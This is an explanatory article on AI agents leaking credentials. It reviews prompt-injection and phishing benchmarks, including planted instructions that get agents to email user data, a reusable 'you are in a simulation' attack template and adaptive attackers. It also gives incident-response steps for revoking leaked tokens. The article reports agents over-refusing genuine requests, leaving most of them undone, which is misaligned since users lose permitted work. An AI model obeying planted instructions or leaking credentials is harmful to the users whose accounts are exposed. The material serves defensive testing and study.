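A test that counts only leaks would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every request, so *CredLeakBench*, a benchmark from the University of Central Florida, measures both leaks and unfinished work. It runs 15 fictional services, including banks and health portals, in a local simulator and gives agents invented passwords and personal details for them. It then tests whether the agents enter these on fake login pages. A leak counts only when values the agent submitted match the invented data, whatever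 the agent wrote about its own behaviour.

Each fake page had one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled domain, a bare IP address, a certificate warning or an unencrypted connection. The benchmark has three settings:

- **Directed** (512 scenarios): the user supplies a link and asks the agent to sign in. Half the links are genuine.
- **Autonomous** (256 scenarios): the user asks the agent to sort an inbox in which one message leads to a login page. Half of these messages are genuine, and the user never asks the agent to sign in.
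- **Recovery** (1,024 scenarios): in most of these, a phishing message concerns something that really needs attention, and the agent can find the genuine address in its stored account data or an earlier email.

The researchers also varied the tone of the user's request and the safety guidance in the agent's instructions. The table gives the results for seven models.

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals | Recovery |
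|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 8.2% |

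A false refusal is a genuine case in which the agent submitted no form. The recovery column gives the share of 672 phishing cases in which the agent logged in at the genuine site without leaking anything. (Most of the Llama figures are averages of the paper's results for each type of guidance.)

Every model leaked in both the directed and the autonomous setting. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked far less in the autonomous setting, but it also left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on fake and genuine cases, fell from 81.1% to 54.9%. An agent that never submitted anything would score 50%. Claude therefore leaked less mostly because it did less, rather than because it could tell fake pages from real ones.

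An agent that submits no form isn't always making a mistake. Someone who asks an agent to sort an inbox may not want it to log in anywhere. In the recovery setting, Opus never leaked and never recovered, but the researchers classed 722 of its 768 responses as escalations, meaning it flagged the problem. Many users would prefer that to an agent that logs in by itself.

### How far to rely on the model's caution

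The models' caution depended heavily on how the request was worded. In the directed setting, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% with a neutral request to 9.4% when the user sounded wary of the link, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. In the autonomous setting, wary instructions led all five commercial models to leave more than 95% of genuine requests undone.

General advice to act safely did little in the directed setting, and Opus leaked slightly more with it (53.6%) than without it (46.9%). Giving the agent the official domain and telling it to compare the two worked much better:

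| Model | Leaks without guidance | Leaks with domain check | False refusals without guidance | False refusals with domain check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

One in eight fake pages used the correct domain over an unencrypted connection. Comparing domain names doesn't catch these pages, which probably explains most of the remaining leaks from the two Claude models. Opus submitted data to 90.6% of them in the directed setting. Unlike a password sent to a criminal's site, a password submitted on one of these pages goes to the right address, but anyone who can read the traffic can copy it.

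Developers can leave both decisions to the software that replaces placeholders with passwords, rather than to the model. Such software can already check the domain, and it could also require an encrypted connection. Together, these checks would stop both faults without making the agent refuse more genuine work, and the model's caution would serve as a backup.

A written rule is less dependable than such a check. When agents in the autonomous setting were told to release data only on official domains, GPT-5.6-luna leaked less and finished more genuine requests. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate also fell, from 16.7% to 6.2%, but its false refusal rate rose from 31.2% to 87.5%. A developer who changes models therefore has to repeat the test, even if the instructions stay the same.

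CredLeakBench measures whether agents give passwords and account details to fake pages. Its rates don't show how often an agent would reveal a session cookie, or how often a planted instruction would extract one.

### Passwords and other data in a banking agent

An older study, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025), did test planted instructions. It simulated a banking agent using AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. While the agent worked on one of 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, it read text that told it to email the user's details to an outsider. The study tested four versions of the text on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

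Passwords leaked less than other data. Five of the six models never complied with attacks requesting only a password, but attacks requesting an account balance and address succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time.

Asking for a password together with other details weakened this protection. With one other detail, two models revealed passwords, in 18.75% and 12.5% of tasks. With two others, four of the six did so at least once. These numbers are small (12.5% is two of 16 tasks), but they suggest that a test which only asks for "the password" may miss leaks that a slightly different request would expose. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test session cookies, and a model that withholds anything labelled "password" may still reveal a long string in a header. The direct requests and planted instructions should therefore use several names for each credential.

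The study also measured what defences cost. The researchers tested GPT-4o on the original 16 tasks, then on 48 tasks that included those 16.

| Defence | Tasks completed (16 tasks) | Attacks that succeeded (16 tasks) | Tasks completed (48 tasks) | Attacks that succeeded (48 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Markers around tool results | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
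| Repeating the user's request | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Attack classifier | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

The completion figures come from runs without an attack. Repeating the user's request after each tool call seemed to stop every attack on 16 tasks but kept the agent from completing most of its tasks, whereas on 48 tasks it reduced completion only a little and stopped only about a third of the attacks. Limiting the agent to the tools it needed looked mediocre on the small set and best on the larger one. A developer choosing a defence from the first 16 tasks could easily have picked the wrong one.

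The models in that study are now old. A newer paper, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), tested planted instructions in invented compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed 10.7% of all the planted instructions, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o, and 2% of those meant to send data out. The same model gave data to 19.9% of the fake pages in CredLeakBench's directed setting, so a low rate on one type of attack is a poor guide to the rate on another.

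### What a clean result proves

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent trials with planted instructions and finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A rate above 1% would make the clean result even less likely, so 1% is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence. For *n* clean trials, a good approximation of this limit is 3/*n*.

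A 1% leak rate is dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The next table applies the same calculation to tests of other sizes.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible leak rate | Chance of a leak in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
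| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Small tests also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. Suppose the agent leaks three times in 300 trials, the developer changes a filter, and the next 300 trials have no leaks. Even if the change did nothing, all three leaks would fall in the earlier batch about one time in eight. The record of which canaries reached the context gives clearer evidence. If the order token appeared in the context in every run before the change and in none afterwards, a few dozen runs are enough to show that the filter now removes it in those situations.

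The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face. Running one planted instruction 300 times measures only how the agent responds to that instruction. Running thirty instructions ten times each tests a wider range of attacks, but the 300 runs still aren't independent, because runs with the same text tend to succeed or fail together.

### Attackers who adapt

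Real attackers drop whatever fails and reuse whatever works, so they can do much better than an average success rate suggests. An average of 0.5% in a test could mean that every attack works 0.5% of the time, or that one attack in 100 works half the time and the rest never work. In the second case, an attacker who finds the working attack has a 50% chance of success against the next victim and about a 97% chance of success against at least one of the next five.

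One large public test looks more like the second case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, usually, keep any sign of it out of the reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

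Only about one in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. One template, in which the attacker told the agent it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Unlike many real attackers, the participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they had only one turn to manipulate the agent. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

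Fixed test sets can make a strong model look safer than it is. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The 95 published attacks all beat Qwen and failed against every commercial model. A developer who tries them on an agent built with one of the same commercial models should expect almost none to work, even if the agent is vulnerable to other attacks.

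The organisers now repeat the competition with new scenarios, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Attackers can also have a model do the rewriting. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker models at rewording planted text so that the target didn't treat it as suspicious.

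To run an adaptive test, the shop would give a tester the agent's instructions, a description of its filters and the result of every attempt, then let them revise the attack for several days. The tester should record how many attempts the first success took and rerun each successful attack about 20 times to measure its reliability. The developer can add these attacks to the regular tests but should keep some back while tuning the defences. Otherwise, the agent may end up passing the tests without being any harder to attack.

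## Responding to a leaked credential

An agent can pass all its tests and still leak a credential later. Once the team has confirmed that the leaked credential is real, its first job is to invalidate it. GitHub's *Organizing remediation efforts for leaked secrets* recommends writing a separate guide for each type of secret. These guides save the most time if they are written before a leak.

### The order of work

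For a session cookie or an API key at the shop, the work might go in this order:

1. End the session on the server by deleting its record from the session database, or revoke the key. Clearing the cookie from the customer's browser doesn't affect a thief's copy.
2. Replace the credential. A customer gets a new cookie by logging in again, but the shop has to install a new API key in every system that used the old one and check that those systems still work.
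3. Review what anyone did with the old credential before it stopped working.
4. Find the copies and delete them.
5. Inform the people and companies affected.
6. Close the entry point.

A permanent fix may take days, so the shop should switch off the faulty tool during the first step. Otherwise the customer logs in again, asks another question, and the same code copies the new cookie into the chat.

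Some services keep an old key working after issuing a new one, so replacing a stolen key doesn't always disable it. *The art of protecting secrets*, from GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, says that after a leak, rotation does nothing and only revocation matters. But GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* tells readers to find out what will break before they rotate. The two pieces of advice don't conflict for a customer's cookie, because ending the session only requires the customer to log in again.

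Revoking the order system's shared token stops order lookups for everyone. If a stranger has the token, the shop should still revoke it immediately, because broken lookups are better than open access to every order. If the only recipient is a known customer who hasn't used it, the shop can reasonably take a few minutes to issue a second token, switch the tool to it and then revoke the first.

The review is harder for a cookie than for a password because the thief and the customer used the same session. The team has to tell their activity apart by network address, browser and timing. It should look first for changes that outlast the session, such as a new email address on the account or an access token that the thief created. Ending the stolen session may leave that token working. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft standard, describes a single request that would revoke all of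 a user's tokens, including any the team hasn't found yet, and prevent new ones until the user logs in again.

### Why deleting the message comes later

Deleting the chat message hides the leaked credential but doesn't revoke it, so anyone who copied it can still use it.

Deleting the message first also destroys evidence the team needs to compute the credential's hash, find the tool result it came from and work out who could read the conversation.

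GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends first revoking or replacing a secret leaked in program code, after which removing it may not be worth the trouble. The guide also warns that deleting the secret can lead people to it, because anyone with an older copy of the project can compare the versions and see what was removed. A colleague with an earlier export of a shared chat could do the same.

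Deletion is still useful after the credential is revoked. The tool result that contained the cookie may also contain the customer's address or another company's key. If a planted instruction caused the leak, that instruction may still be in the conversation or the agent's memory and could make the agent leak the replacement credential.

### How long a stolen JWT keeps working

The shop can end an ordinary session by deleting its record, but a self-contained JWT has no record to delete. Each service checks the signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the server that issued the token. *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, which AARC wrote for research networks, notes that the standard method for revoking tokens may therefore not work on signed ones.

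Suppose customer 5510 logs in at 09:00 and receives a JWT that lasts eight hours. The agent sends it to a stranger soon afterwards, and the team confirms the leak at 11:00. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewals, but the stranger can use the leaked JWT for another six hours unless the server can reject it.

| Action at 11:00 | When the stolen token stops working | Who needs a new token |
|---|---|---|
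| Wait | 17:00 | Nobody before then |
| Add the token to a revocation list | When every service has the updated list | Customer 5510 |
| Change the signing key | When every service rejects the old key | Every customer |
| Give new tokens a 15-minute life | 17:00 | Nobody before then |

Shortening the token lifetime doesn't affect a token that has already been issued, because its expiry time is one of the signed claims. If the shop had used 15-minute tokens from the start, this one would have expired at 09:15, long before anyone noticed the leak.

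**Revocation lists.** OWASP's *JSON Web Token Cheat Sheet for Java* describes a shared database table that stores the SHA-256 hash of each revoked token, so a thief who reads the table gets nothing usable. Each entry has to stay until its token expires. If 1,000 customers log out every hour and each logout adds one eight-hour token, the list holds at most about 8,000 entries, or 256 kilobytes of hashes. That is small enough for every service to keep its own copy and avoid a database lookup for each request. If the copies were updated every five minutes, the stranger would have at most five more minutes instead of six hours.

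A list of hashes can fail because some software ignores unused bits at the end of an encoded signature. A thief can change the last character to get a token that still passes the signature check but has a different hash. Listing the token's identifier instead avoids this because the signature protects it, though the identifier is an optional claim. The shop can also store a cutoff time for each customer and reject any token issued before it. Setting customer 5510's cutoff to 11:00 invalidates all of that customer's earlier tokens, if the tokens record their issue time.

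*Notification of Revoked Tokens in ACE* (Tiloca, 2025) describes a standard way for registered devices to fetch a revocation list or subscribe to it. The method is meant for small devices with unreliable connections, which need long-lived tokens.

Changing the signing key invalidates every token signed with the old one. Customers who have refresh tokens can get new JWTs automatically and may not notice. A thief with a refresh token could also get a new JWT, so the team has to revoke that refresh token before changing the key.

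If the signing key has leaked, the shop has to change it, because the thief can create new tokens that aren't on any list of revoked tokens. A single leaked JWT can also let the thief do this if the shop signs its tokens with a weak shared secret. OWASP warns that an attacker can test guesses at the secret against a captured token on their own computer, and recommends a random secret of at least 64 characters. Guessing works even after the token expires, so the shop still needs to replace a weak secret.

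*Evaluating the Performance of a Novel JWT Revocation Strategy* (Jánoky, Ekler and Levendovszky, 2021) compared the overhead of the remedies in a five-minute simulation with 100 clients. Short-lived tokens had a measured overhead of 0.22, a revocation list 0.41 and key changes 3.17. The paper gives no unit, but its prediction for key changes matches its formula if the numbers are seconds of processing per second of operation.

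Changing the key is still reasonable in an emergency, despite the high figure for key changes in the simulation. The simulation changed the key at every logout, about every 1.2 seconds, whereas a shop responding to a leak changes it once. Issuing a token took 28 milliseconds on the test computer. At that speed, issuing new tokens to 100,000 customers would take about 47 minutes of processing, which the shop could split among several servers.

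Jánoky and colleagues propose putting users into groups, each with its own key. With 20 groups, changing one group's key would affect about 5,000 of the 100,000 customers. The measured overhead was 0.45, close to that of a revocation list, but the shop would have to set up the groups before a leak.

OWASP describes tying a JWT to a cookie by putting a random value in an HttpOnly cookie and the value's hash in the JWT. The server rejects a JWT that arrives without the matching cookie, so someone who steals only the JWT can't use it. OWASP says this reduces the need for a revocation list. The cookie gives less protection against an agent's mistakes, because a tool that returns complete request headers reveals both the JWT and the cookie.

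How long a token should last depends on which of these remedies a service has. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, sets a basic lifetime and allows it to vary with capabilities such as revocation and compromise detection. An eight-hour lifetime is much easier to justify if the shop can refuse a stolen token within five minutes.

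### Searching for copies

The entry point shows where to start, since the team can follow the credential from there through each system that stored it.

| Where to search | What a team may overlook |
|---|---|
| Chat history | Shared links, exports and attached screenshots |
| Traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did | Tool arguments and error messages, including copies at monitoring companies |
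| Memory stores | Summaries of the conversation and search indexes built from them |
| Generated code | Scripts and settings files that the agent wrote |
| Support tickets | Notification emails that quote the conversation |
| Backups | Older copies of everything above |

The search should cover encoded forms of the credential as well as plain text, and someone has to look through the images attached to the conversation and its tickets. If the credential still works, as an unrevoked JWT would, the team should export the records and search them on its own machine, because typing the value into a search tool could leave another usable copy in that tool's logs.

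If the agent saved generated code containing a credential in a shared project, revoking the credential protects the shop even from copies it can't delete. GitHub explains that a deleted secret can survive in other people's copies, in cached pages and in the pull requests where developers discussed the change. A colleague with an old copy can also accidentally restore the secret when they next upload their work. Chen and colleagues found leaked credentials surviving in this way after the original developers had removed them.

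Editing a single record inside a backup is often impractical, so the shop may have to let old backups expire on schedule. Until then, restoring one can make a revoked credential work again. A session database backed up the night before the leak was found may still contain the stolen session, and a restored revocation list would lack the latest entries. The restore instructions should therefore include repeating recent revocations before the system goes back online.

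### Records for the investigation

HashiCorp's *Secret remediation best practices* lists what investigators need to know about a secret, including who had access to it, when they used it and when it last changed. For an agent, they also need to know which tool result or message brought the credential into the context and where the model sent it. A record of the shop's leak might look like this:

```
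Credential:      JWT for customer 5510
SHA-256 hash:    INVENTED-HASH
Valid:           09:00 to 17:00
Permissions:     Read and change own orders
Entry point:     Response headers from the order tool
Recipient:       Unknown server, 09:12
Last known use:  10:41, from an unfamiliar address
Revoked:         11:04, by revocation list
Copies found:    Chat history, two traces, one support ticket
```

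Recording a hash of a leaked token lets the team recognise the token if it appears in another log. A hash is safe to record for a long random value but not for a password or PIN, because someone who reads the record can hash likely guesses until one matches. For passwords and PINs, the record should use an internal reference number instead.

The surrounding logs need redacting too. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies, signed links and secrets in URLs, but keeping the connection name, the result of the access check and the identifiers that link entries about the same request. An investigator can then still trace a request through the system.

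HashiCorp advises having a process for removing secrets from logs while preserving the logs' integrity. One way is to replace the credential with a marker, leave the timestamps and order of entries unchanged, and record who made the edit and when. If lawyers need the original, the team can keep an encrypted copy that only a few people can open and set a date for deleting it.

### Warning users before misuse is certain

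A company often has to decide whether to warn people before it finishes reviewing a leak. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and applications, faced this decision in 2024. Its Spaces service runs users' applications and stores the keys and tokens those applications need.

At the end of May 2024, Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to Spaces in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* and said it suspected that someone had reached some of the stored secrets. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* covered the announcement while the extent of the access was still unclear. Hugging Face had already revoked some Hugging Face tokens found among the secrets and emailed their owners. It advised users to replace any key or token and to consider tokens with narrower permissions. It also hired outside investigators and reported the incident to law enforcement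 and data protection authorities.

Advising replacement this early was sensible, because replacing a key that nobody had stolen took little time, and waiting for proof might have given a thief weeks of access. Hugging Face could revoke its own tokens, but users had to replace keys from other companies themselves. The shop would likewise have to ask the courier to revoke a leaked courier key, and ask customers to replace any keys they had pasted into the chat.

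The disclosure describes an intruder's access to the platform's store of secrets, not a model leaking them. Kenney and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish that the intruder took or misused all of the secrets. The case shows why a platform that holds many users' credentials needs a quick way to revoke them, but it provides no evidence of how often models reveal credentials in chat.

The shop should tell customer 5510 when the token leaked, what someone could do with it and what to check, such as recent orders and the email address on the account. The message shouldn't include the token. In the EU, a company normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, so the shop may have to start this work before the review ends.

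### Closing the entry point

The fault that exposed one customer's token has probably exposed others. The shop should search its saved tool results for every response that contains the same header, then revoke any credentials it finds that still work.

To check the repair, the developer can replay the conversation that caused the leak on a test copy of the agent seeded with canaries, once with the old code and once with the new. If no canary reaches the context even with the old code, the developer may have fixed the wrong fault, so the tool should stay off.
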